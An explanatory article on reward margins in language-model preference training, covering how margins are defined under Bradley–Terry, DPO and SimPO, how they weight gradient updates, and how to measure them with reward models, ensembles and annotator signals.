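# Reward margins in preference training of language models: how they are distributed and why their spread matters

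## What a reward margin is and what its distribution describes

A reward margin is the score of a chosen response minus the score of a rejected one. The two responses come from the data used in preference training, where developers teach a language model which of two plausible answers people would rather have. Each preference pair in the data consists of a prompt x and two responses, one labelled chosen (y_w, for "winning") and the other labelled rejected (y_l, for "losing"). Each pair has one margin, so a dataset of sixty thousand pairs has sixty thousand margins. Their distribution shows how often the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, and by how much.

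Three datasets recur in this research. Anthropic HH (helpful and harmless) comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn, or the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. Bai, Jones and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the other 160,000 or so equally. Reddit TL;DR, from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), contains 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. UltraFeedback, from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), uses ratings from GPT-4 instead of human labels. It contains four responses to each of 63,967 instructions, each rated from 1 to 5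 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common "binarized" version with about 61,100 training pairs, in which the chosen response is the one with the highest overall score and the rejected response is picked at random from the other three.

The usual test of the trained model is AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. The comparison is biased towards long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that when GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The paper calculates a length-controlled win rate by fitting a regression that predicts the result of each comparison from the model, the instruction and the difference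 in length, then setting the length term to zero. With this correction, the win rates for the same two prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

### From scores to probabilities

What turns a difference of scores into a statement about preference is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l as

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = exp r(x, y_w) / [exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

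where r is the reward, or score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. A margin of 0 means even odds. A margin of 1 means 73%, a margin of 3 means 95%, and a margin of −1 means 27%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. A single score of 4.1 is therefore meaningless without the score beside it.

A reward model is a network that produces such scores. To build one, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries and added a layer that outputs one number. They trained it to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the pairs. The loss is small when the margin is large and positive, and it grows almost in proportion to the margin's size when the margin is negative.

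Whether the resulting margins can be read as probabilities is an empirical question. Bai and colleagues plotted how often their reward models agreed with the human label at each size of score difference and compared the result with the sigmoid curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely. Models trained on the mix of helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident, meaning people preferred the higher-scored response a little more often than the margin implied. Both results hold for pairs like those in the models' training data.

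### The rewards inside DPO and SimPO

In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second round of training then uses the reward model. The model being trained, called the policy π_θ, learns to produce responses with high reward, but it is penalized for moving away from a fixed reference model π_ref, which is usually the policy's starting point. A factor β sets the strength of the penalty.

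Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The argument of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. The best policy for a reward r is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives

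r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so when one reward is subtracted from the other, Z(x) cancels. Putting what is left into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the DPO loss for one pair:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β times a log-probability ratio in place of the network's score. The policy, measured against the reference, acts as its own reward model. The quantity inside the sigmoid is a margin, which also determines how strongly the pair influences the model's update.

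SimPO changes the score. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that the reference model plays no part when the trained model writes text, so a reward defined relative to it can improve without the chosen response becoming the likelier one. They used the policy's average log-probability per token instead, and subtracted a fixed target margin γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ ),

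where |y| is the length of a response in tokens. With γ above zero the chosen response has to win by more than γ before the loss counts it as ahead. Values of β from 2.0 to 2.5 and of γ from 0.5 to 1.5 worked well across their set-ups.

### One pair, several margins

In an invented preference pair, the prompt is a question about getting red wine out of a cotton shirt. The chosen response covers blotting, salt, cold water and detergent in 60 tokens, and the rejected one covers blotting and rinsing in 20. The policy is partway through DPO training with β = 0.1. It gives the chosen response a log-probability of −90 and the rejected one −40, while the reference model gives them −110 and −45.

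| Kind of margin | Scorer | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating gap | Language-model judge, mean of four ratings from 1 to 5 | 4.50 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| Explicit margin | Separate reward model | 1.2 | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Log-probability margin | Policy, whole response | −90 | −40 | −50 |
| Log-probability margin, per token | Policy, averaged over length | −1.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
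| Implicit margin | Policy relative to reference, times β | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The judge's margin slightly favors the labeled preference, while the reward model's margin goes against it. The total and per-token log-probability margins have opposite signs because every extra token lowers the total, which puts a response three times as long at a large disadvantage. SimPO with β = 2 would double the per-token margin to 1.0, and subtracting a target margin of 1.0 would leave zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50% in that loss. DPO, with an implicit margin of +1.5, already gives the label a probability of 82%.

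The last line is the oddest because the implicit margin is positive even though the policy assigns the rejected response a far higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains this by rewriting the implicit margin as β times the policy's log-probability margin minus β times the reference model's. Here that is −5.0 − (−6.5) = 1.5. The implicit margin is positive because it reflects how training changed the log-probability margin, in this case from −65 to −50, regardless of which response is still more probable.

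This is common in real data. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training on UltraFeedback, almost half of the training pairs with a positive implicit margin had a negative log-probability margin per token. Chen and colleagues found that most preference-trained models give the chosen response the higher probability in less than 60% of pairs on common datasets. The rate also depends on how length is treated. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an openly available DPO model, ranked 42% of pairs correctly by whole-response probability and 54% by the per-token average.

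Explicit and implicit margins can also disagree. On UltraFeedback, *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation between the two, and some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones.

Papers also compute different quantities under the same name. Deng and colleagues leave β out of the implicit margin, which at β = 0.1 makes every value ten times larger. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranks pairs by the absolute value of the margin, so a large margin against the label looks the same as an equally large one in favor of it. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) defines the margin for any scoring function, then uses the plain log-probability margin to sort pairs into batches. A reported margin is hard to interpret without knowing the scorer, the scaling and whether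 the sign was kept.

### Three regions of the distribution

Ru and colleagues divide the distribution into three parts. They interpret large positive margins as clear preferences, margins near zero as ambiguous preferences, and negative margins as disagreement between the scorer and the label. The parts have no natural boundaries, and each can have more than one cause.

A clearly positive explicit margin usually reflects an obvious difference in quality. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about relieving work stress, where advice to share one's worries scores 0.8 and advice to get drunk scores 0.1. In their ambiguous pair, which answers the same question, a suggestion to go hiking scores 0.9 and one to stretch during breaks scores 0.8. If these scores were Bradley–Terry rewards, the margins of 0.7 and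 0.1 would give the higher-scoring answer a 67% and a 52% chance of being preferred, so even the "unambiguous" pair would be far from certain. What counts as a large margin depends on the scorer's scale. An implicit margin measures how far the policy has already moved towards the label, so a large one is not direct evidence of a difference in quality.

Pairs with near-zero margins are harder to interpret. Both responses may be good, both may be bad, they may differ in ways that people weigh differently, or the scorer may fail to detect a difference that is obvious to a person. Implicit margins can also be zero because of how training starts. DPO normally starts with the policy identical to the reference, so at the first step every implicit margin is exactly zero, even for pairs in which one response is much better. The distribution of implicit margins at that point contains no information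 about the data, although the log-probability margins can already be widely scattered.

A negative margin sometimes means that the label is wrong. Agreement between annotators is modest. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, while Stiennon and colleagues report 77% between researchers and labellers and 73% among researchers. But negative margins would appear even with a perfect scorer and careful annotators. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is truly better by a margin of 1 still loses 27% of comparisons, and each loss enters the dataset as a pair with a negative margin. These losses should be most common when the true margin is small.

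The scorer itself can be wrong. Bai and colleagues found three test pairs on which their reward model was confidently wrong, and in all three it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. Huang and colleagues describe a wrong label that could not be detected from the explicit margin. A reward model had scored the chosen response 6.2 points above the rejected one, but the rejected response contained the correct answer, and the policy's implicit margin was −5.5. The reward model had also assigned the labels in that dataset, so its own margins could never be negative, and finding the mistake required a second scorer.

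### Three things called spread

Writers on this subject use "variance" and "spread" for three quantities that are easy to confuse.

One kind of spread is the variation in margins across a whole dataset. It depends on the pairs and the scorer, and the order in which training presents the pairs does not affect it.

Spread can also be measured within a training batch, the small group of pairs that the model processes before each update, and it then depends on how the pairs are grouped. For example, a dataset might have eight pairs with margins −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2, split into two batches of four. If one batch holds the four lowest margins and the other the four highest, the variance within each is 0.25. If each batch holds one pair of each value, the variance within each is 1.25, the same as in the full dataset. Sorting the pairs doesn't change the total variance, but it moves most of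 it from within the batches to between them.

The last quantity, reward variance, concerns a single prompt and need not involve the dataset's pairs at all. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the variance of a reward model's scores over responses that the policy itself would write to that prompt. They link low values to slow reinforcement learning. It equals half the expected squared difference in reward between two independently sampled responses:

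Var[r(x, y)] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²].

Reward variance is independent of accuracy because it measures how far apart the scores are, and accuracy depends only on their order. Doubling all the rewards multiplies the variance by four without changing accuracy, so comparing variance between reward models requires a common scale.

Ru and colleagues note that if a policy could produce only the two responses in a preference pair, each with probability one half, its reward variance on that prompt would be a quarter of the squared margin. A real policy spreads its probability over a huge number of responses, and the stored pair, often written by other models, may include none of the likely ones. Squaring also removes the margin's sign, which shows whether the rewards agree with the preference label, so margins of −2 and +2 contribute equally. Even in the two-response case, reward variance can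 be high when the margins have no spread. If every margin in a dataset is exactly +5, the margins don't vary across the dataset or within any batch, but the reward variance on every prompt is 6.25.

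## How a pair's margin sets the size of its update

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest, and each step moves the parameters the opposite way. In DPO, how much a pair contributes to a step depends on its current implicit margin.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

Let m be the implicit margin of one pair, with β already included, so that the DPO loss is −log σ(m). Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model does not change during training, so only the policy's two log-probabilities contribute to the derivative of m. By the chain rule,

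∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)].

Moving the parameters in the direction of the bracketed term makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor β σ(−m) is the pair's weight. Under the implicit rewards, σ(m) is the probability of the label, so σ(−m) is the probability of the opposite label.

| Scaled implicit margin m | Loss | σ(−m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
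| −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A pair's weight, σ(−m), changes by a larger factor when its margin m rises from 0 than when it falls by the same amount. Going from 0 to 4 cuts the weight by a factor of 28, while going from 0 to −4 about doubles it. A pair at −40 would have hardly any more weight than one at −4, because σ(−m) cannot exceed 1. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

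An invented batch of eight pairs shows how the weights add up.

| Implicit margin | Pairs | σ(−m) for each | Share of the batch's total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 1 | 0.982 | 31% |
| −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 23% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.500 | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.269 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.119 | 4% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.018 | 1% |

The two pairs with negative margins carry more than half of the total weight, and the four with positive margins carry about 14%. This is useful if the policy misranks the two negative pairs, but if their labels are wrong, most of the batch's weight goes to mislabeled examples. *FocalPO* (2025) addresses this risk with a bell-shaped weight that is highest near a margin of zero and lower for badly misordered pairs.

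The size of an update depends on the length of the bracket as well as the weight. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small coding example in which the task is to return the largest number in a list and the chosen answer is `max(xs)`. One rejected answer is `min(xs)`. Another is `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails only when every number is negative. The paper describes each answer by two features: whether it picks the maximum (+1) or the minimum (−1), and whether it adds a floor at zero (1 or 0). The chosen answer is then (1, 0), and the rejected ones are (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Subtracting each rejected answer from the chosen one gives (2, 0) for the first pair and (0, −1) for the second. With equal weights, the first pair moves the model twice as far as the second, and towards picking the maximum. The second pair only discourages the floor, because both of its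 answers pick the maximum.

### Equal weights at the start

When DPO starts from its own reference model, every implicit margin is zero, so every pair begins with the same weight, β/2. The formula doesn't include the explicit margin, so two pairs start with equal weight even if a reward model puts one chosen response 0.1 points ahead and the other 7 points ahead.

Cai and colleagues write the first gradient for a whole dataset as −β/2 times the difference between the average gradient of the chosen responses and that of the rejected ones. Only this mean difference affects the first update. The rest of the distribution starts to affect updates once some pairs' margins have changed more than others', giving the pairs different weights.

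In *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) train networks on routing and packing problems, where software can score any solution exactly. They object to losses that ignore the explicit gap, because under standard preference training two solutions whose scores differ by 0.01 give the same preference signal as two that differ by 10. They multiply each pair's loss by 1 + λ × (gap / average gap in the batch), and this beat the unweighted loss on all four kinds of problem they tried. The case for weighting text pairs this way is weaker, because the gap comes from a scorer that can be wrong.

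SimPO has no reference model to cancel the starting log-probabilities, so its weights differ from the first step. If Δ is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, the weight is β[1 − σ(βΔ − γ)], as *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the starting factors are:

| Per-token difference Δ | βΔ − γ | 1 − σ(βΔ − γ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | −2 | 0.881 |
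| 0 | −1 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.119 |

A SimPO pair therefore starts with a small weight if the model already assigns the chosen response a much higher per-token likelihood than the rejected one. This likelihood gap doesn't measure quality, so a large explicit reward gap changes the weight only if the policy's probabilities happen to reflect it. β and γ control how quickly the weight falls, so tuning them is part of fitting the loss to the data.

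### The margin that minimises the loss

Suppose that many people compare the same two responses, A and B, and a fraction ω of them prefer A. If m is now the margin of A over B, the average loss is

g(m) = −ω log σ(m) − (1 − ω) log σ(−m).

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give its derivative as σ(m) − ω. The loss is lowest where that equals zero, at

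m* = log[ω / (1 − ω)],

which is the log-odds of the preference. An even split gives a best margin of 0, a 75% preference gives 1.10 and a 90% preference gives 2.20. In DPO with β = 0.1, reaching 1.10 means shifting the log-probability margin by 11 from its starting value.

When 75% of labels favor A and 25% favor B, training settles at a margin of 1.10 because the two groups' contributions to the gradient cancel. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) writes the DPO gradient with separate terms for labels in each direction. At this margin, each label favoring A pushes the margin up with a factor of 0.25, and each label favoring B pushes it down with a factor of 0.75. Multiplying each factor by its share of the labels gives 0.1875 in both directions.

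A typical training pair has only one label, so ω is 1 and the derivative is −σ(−m), which never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps raising the margin, but more and more slowly. For a single pair whose bracket keeps the same length, the training time needed to raise the margin from 0 to m is proportional to e^m + m − 1. In those units, reaching a margin of 2 takes 8.4, 4 takes about 58, and 8 takes nearly 3,000. The loss is also the same whether 55% or 99% of people would have agreed with the label.

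Pairs share parameters, which limits how far their margins grow. If a dataset contains thousands of choices between a brief answer and a thorough one, and the labels conflict, the model cannot satisfy them all by changing how much it favours brevity in general. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest, on average, to the real preference rates, with frequently compared pairs counting for more. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Labels on similar pairs can therefore serve the same purpose as repeated labels on one pair. This limit on the margins weakens when a large model trains long enough to memorise individual pairs.

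Another way to get a finite best margin is to replace each pair's yes-or-no label with a target probability. Direct Nash Optimization, which repeatedly trains a model on comparisons of its own answers, does this in its theoretical form. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested the practical form, which keeps only pairs with a large rating gap, on the reasoning that their target probabilities are close enough to 1 for the ordinary one-label loss to be a fair approximation. The cut-off mattered little. Raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 moved the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.4 points, although each setting had only one run.

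Zhang and colleagues instead add a loss for the reversed label, with a constant weight of 1. The total loss is lowest when the margin is log(1 + λ × gap / average gap). With λ = 1, this margin is 0.69 for a pair with an average gap and zero for a tie.

### Why near-zero pairs are both informative and noisy

Some researchers call pairs with margins near zero the most informative part of a dataset, others call them the noisiest, and both can be right. Let m now be the true margin, the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other, so that a label favors that response with probability p = σ(m). The variance of a single label is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when m = 0 and falls to 0.018 when m = 4.

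Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. For one label it equals the squared slope of p with respect to m, divided by the label's variance. The slope is also p(1 − p), so

information about m = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

A comparison gives the most information about the margin when the margin is zero. Labels are noisiest there, but the slope of the preference rate with respect to the margin is also steepest, and the information depends on the square of that slope. One comparison at zero holds 14 times as much information about the margin as one at 4. The same slope appears in reward-model updates. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) linearizes the Bradley–Terry model around the current estimate. In that approximation, the slope multiplies the difference in reward gradients and peaks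 at 0.25 when the two rewards are equal.

Knowing the size of a margin is different from knowing which response is better. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell a margin of +δ from one of −δ. For an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is 4 labels when δ = 1 and 325 when δ = 0.1. A dataset with one label per pair has far fewer than 325. At a true margin of 0.1, 47.5% of labels favor the worse response.

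Xing also argues that an even split can occur either because the responses are close in value or because they differ in a way that people rarely notice, such as a subtle factual error. In Xing's model, limited attention multiplies the true gap by a factor a, and the information about that gap becomes a²p(1 − p). A true gap of 4 with a = 0.1 produces a 60–40 split and an information value of 0.0024, about a hundredth of what a truly even pair provides under full attention. The labels alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so a near-zero margin does not guarantee that a pair is informative.

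#### Similar responses have less to teach

A reward model does not learn a separate margin for each pair. It learns parameters that all pairs share, and this changes the calculation. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Each comparison then contributes

p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where d is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Two almost identical responses have p near 0.5, but d is close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing.

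If there is only one feature and its true weight is 1, the margin m equals the feature difference, and the information about the weight is m²p(1 − p). This is 0.0025 at a margin of 0.1, peaks at 0.44 near 2.4, and drops to 0.28 at 4. The most informative comparison is therefore one that people decide the same way about 92% of the time. With many features, a pair can also have a large d and a margin near zero, for instance when one answer is more accurate and the other much clearer. Such a pair shows how people trade accuracy against clarity, which a pair of near-duplicates cannot do. Near-duplicates can also lead DPO to lower the probability of both responses, which is called likelihood displacement.

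Shen and colleagues tested the argument by training reward models on pairs chosen by eight different rules. They used Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts and responses from three language models, with an existing reward model in place of human annotators. One rule picked the pairs with predicted probabilities nearest 0.5, and another picked the pairs with the largest predicted reward difference. A third, called D-optimal design, maximized the determinant of the summed information matrix, which favors pairs that are uncertain and differ in varied ways. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal design, or by a variant that takes earlier labels into account, ranked new responses best and gave the most stable results. The rule that picked pairs near 0.5 improved the most when the researchers allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, which fits the theory because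 two such answers can have similar rewards and very different features. Because the labels were simulated, the experiments don't show how well the rules would work with human annotators, who may overlook differences.

Cai and colleagues tested the role of similarity in DPO itself, on programming problems where label noise is not an issue because the chosen answers had passed an execution check and every rejected answer had failed at least one unit test. To train a 14-billion-parameter model, they collected several wrong answers per prompt from each of a number of source models. When selecting rejected answers from these, they favored either those that were likely under the starting policy or those that were unlikely. Favoring the unlikely ones produced a better model for every source. With answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the trained model solved 63.1% of test problems when unlikely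 answers were favored and 61.9% when likely ones were. Their explanation is that likely wrong answers tend to share most of their features with the correct answer. The differences are small, however, and the size of the rejected answers' starting gradients did not reliably predict which source would work best.

### When margins limit learning and when coverage does

Pukdee and colleagues ask how well a reward model trained on pairs will rank new responses. A fitted model ranks two responses correctly whenever its error in their margin is smaller than the true margin. From this they derive a lower bound on accuracy:

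accuracy ≥ P(|Δ*| ≥ k) − D·C / (k²λ), for the best choice of k > 0.

Here Δ* is the true margin between two randomly drawn test responses, C is a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, and D is a constant. The connectivity of the data, λ, measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. When λ is low, two scoring functions can agree on nearly every training pair and still disagree about the test responses.

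A large true margin helps here because the ranking can stay correct even when the scores are imprecise. This is consistent with the information argument, because Fisher information measures how precisely the labels determine the scores, not whether the ranking is correct.

The researchers tested the theory on 16 artificial items with known scores. In one experiment, they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ranks, which kept the order but widened the smallest gaps. Accuracy rose, especially when there were few training pairs and on test pairs whose original scores were close. The advantage shrank with enough training data.

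In another experiment, the researchers multiplied all the true scores by a constant. Small constants put learning in what they call the margin-dominated regime, where the true gaps are too small to learn and choosing better-connected pairs does not help. Large constants put it in the connectivity-dominated regime, where the gaps are wide enough but the pairs cover the responses poorly. In that regime, choosing rejected responses to increase connectivity improved accuracy. Very easy and very hard rejected responses both reduced connectivity, which the researchers estimated at 3.3 when they drew rejected responses uniformly, 0.03 when they drew mostly low-scoring (easy) ones and 0.006 when they drew mostly high-scoring (hard) ones.

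They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) and SHP (based on votes on Reddit answers). They tested all the models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a strong reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
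| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat both safety-related datasets despite having the smallest margins, which suggests that its coverage compensated. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity, but it also had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test. PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed Anthropic HH despite smaller margins and lower connectivity, so these two measures do not fully determine the ranking of even these four datasets.

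## How to measure the margins of a dataset

The five steps in measuring the margins of a dataset are choosing a scorer, scoring both responses in every pair, putting the margins on a usable scale, summarising them, and checking them against independent labels. The choice of scorer matters most, because two scorers can give the same pair margins with opposite signs.

### Choosing a scorer

Scoring responses with a single public reward model takes the least compute of any way to get explicit margins. Deng and colleagues scored 100,000 responses in about two hours on four A100 GPUs. At that rate, scoring all the pairs in UltraFeedback would take about two and a half hours.

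The risk is that the reward model predicts the dataset's preferences poorly. Deng and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led its size class on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On Anthropic HH, training on the 2,000 pairs with the largest positive margins under this model gave a win rate of 82%, compared with 84% for 2,000 random pairs. Reward models also give different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found this in four leading models, using questions with several equally correct answers. A small margin may therefore not reflect any difference in quality.

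A small DPO model gives implicit margins without much compute. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 random pairs and used it to score the whole dataset. Its margins correlated strongly with those of a 1-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the scorer can be much smaller than the model that will train on the data. On HH, picking pairs by these margins worked far better (92%) than picking them with the reward model. On TL;DR, it did worse than random choice (31% against 46.5%), and the reward model did best (66%). Such a scorer also learns from the dataset's own labels, so it can learn a systematic labelling error and produce margins that agree with the wrong labels.

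Ratings from a language-model judge require at least one model call per pair, and they are coarse. An average of four whole-number ratings, for example, moves in steps of 0.25. Judges also agree much more about wide gaps than narrow ones. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two other judges each ranked four responses per prompt. GPT-4.1's rankings had correlations of 0.48 and 0.51 with those of the other two, which means that each put about three quarters of response pairs in the same order as GPT-4.1. But where GPT-4.1 ranked a biased response first and an unbiased one last, the other judges agreed more than 99% of the time.

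### Averaging over an ensemble

A reward model's scores include some random error from training. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data. On a 1–20 scale, the variance of the ten scores for one preferred response was typically between 3.8 and 5.1, which is a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this variation is a constant offset that cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's to get the margin. The variance of the margins averaged 2.37 on chat prompts and only 0.09 on reasoning prompts. Margins are steadier than scores, but on chat data a margin of 1 from a single model could easily have the wrong sign.

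Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, applied an ensemble to Anthropic HH. They trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same pairs, changing only the order of the data. If d_m is the margin that model m gives a pair, the pair's mean and standard deviation are

μ = (1/10) Σ d_m and s = √[(1/10) Σ (d_m − μ)²].

The mean was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those pairs with their labels. Many other means were only slightly above zero. Three of their examples show the range:

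| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to study efficiently | Calls it a tough question | Gives several study tips | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with a running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Supplies an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by mean margin into 20 groups. The standard deviation formed a U-shaped curve, flat in the middle and rising towards both ends. They concluded that models tend to disagree about strong preferences and serious labelling errors. But differences in scale could produce the same curve. If one model's scores are 1.2 times another's, their margins differ by 0.2 when the second model's margin is 1 and by 2 when it is 10, even though the models agree about every preference. In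 the table, the standard deviation is 13% of the mean's absolute value for the first pair and 11% for the last, but about 80 times the mean for the middle one. The models disagree most about the size of a margin when it is extreme, but they disagree most about which response is better when the margin is near zero.

To test the mean margins, the researchers sorted the held-out validation pairs by mean margin, split them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the highest group, 54.4% in a group near zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. This is good evidence that pairs with very negative margins tend to be mislabelled. It doesn't show that a quarter of HH is mislabelled, because the lowest group is only about 3% of the validation set, and pairs just below zero probably resemble those just above it.

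#### What has changed since 2024

The ten models shared a starting point, which weakens the design. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already found that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to share errors and agree with each other more than models with different pretraining. A low standard deviation can therefore mean that all ten models are wrong in the same way.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares two ways to find wrong labels. The older one averages the margins of eight models trained on the dataset itself. In the other, six public reward models vote on whether each label is wrong. For each method, Yeh and Li removed the flagged pairs, trained Llama 3 8B on the rest with DPO, and scored the trained model's answers with a separate reward model.

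| Dataset | No cleaning | Averaged margins | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 |

Voting did better than averaging the margins on all four datasets, even though Yeh and Li reported averaging at whichever removal rate worked best. But with GPT-4o as the judge, averaging came out slightly ahead on UltraFeedback. The comparison also doesn't show whether the origin of the models or the rule for combining them helped, because both changed at once. Voting keeps the sign of each margin but discards its size, which matters to anyone studying the distribution. Dividing each model's margins by their standard deviation before averaging would keep both.

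Ensembles also take less compute to train than they used to. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) froze a 2-billion-parameter base model and trained only the small output layers on top, which had 20,480 parameters in all. But the members of such an ensemble share nearly all their parameters, so their agreement is even weaker evidence.

### Signals from the people who chose

Annotators can also reveal how strong a preference is through how long they take to choose, how strong they say the preference is, or how many of them agree. These signals are never negative because they measure only the strength of the choice people made. They can identify weak labels, but cannot by themselves show that a label is wrong.

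Response time costs nothing extra if the annotation software records it. The usual theory is the drift–diffusion model, which *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies to preference data. In this model, evidence drifts at a rate equal to the difference in reward, m, with random noise added, until it reaches +½ (one response) or −½ (the other). The probability of each choice is then the Bradley–Terry probability, and the average time is

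E[T] = tanh(m/2) / (2m).

People take 0.25 time units on average to judge a near-tie and 0.12 to judge a pair with a margin of 4. If many people judge the same pair and each choice is coded as +½ or −½, the average choice divided by the average time equals the margin, m.

Real response times also depend on the reader's speed and the length of the text. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, and use only their order. Suppose that an annotator decided one comparison faster than another, and that the reward model gives them margins s₁ and s₂. The method maximises

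[e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1)] × [e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)].

The 1 in each denominator comes from an imaginary comparison with a margin of zero. Ranking it last pushes both margins above zero. Margins of 2 and 0.5 give a product of 0.46. Swapping them, so that the slower choice has the larger margin, lowers the product to 0.14. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

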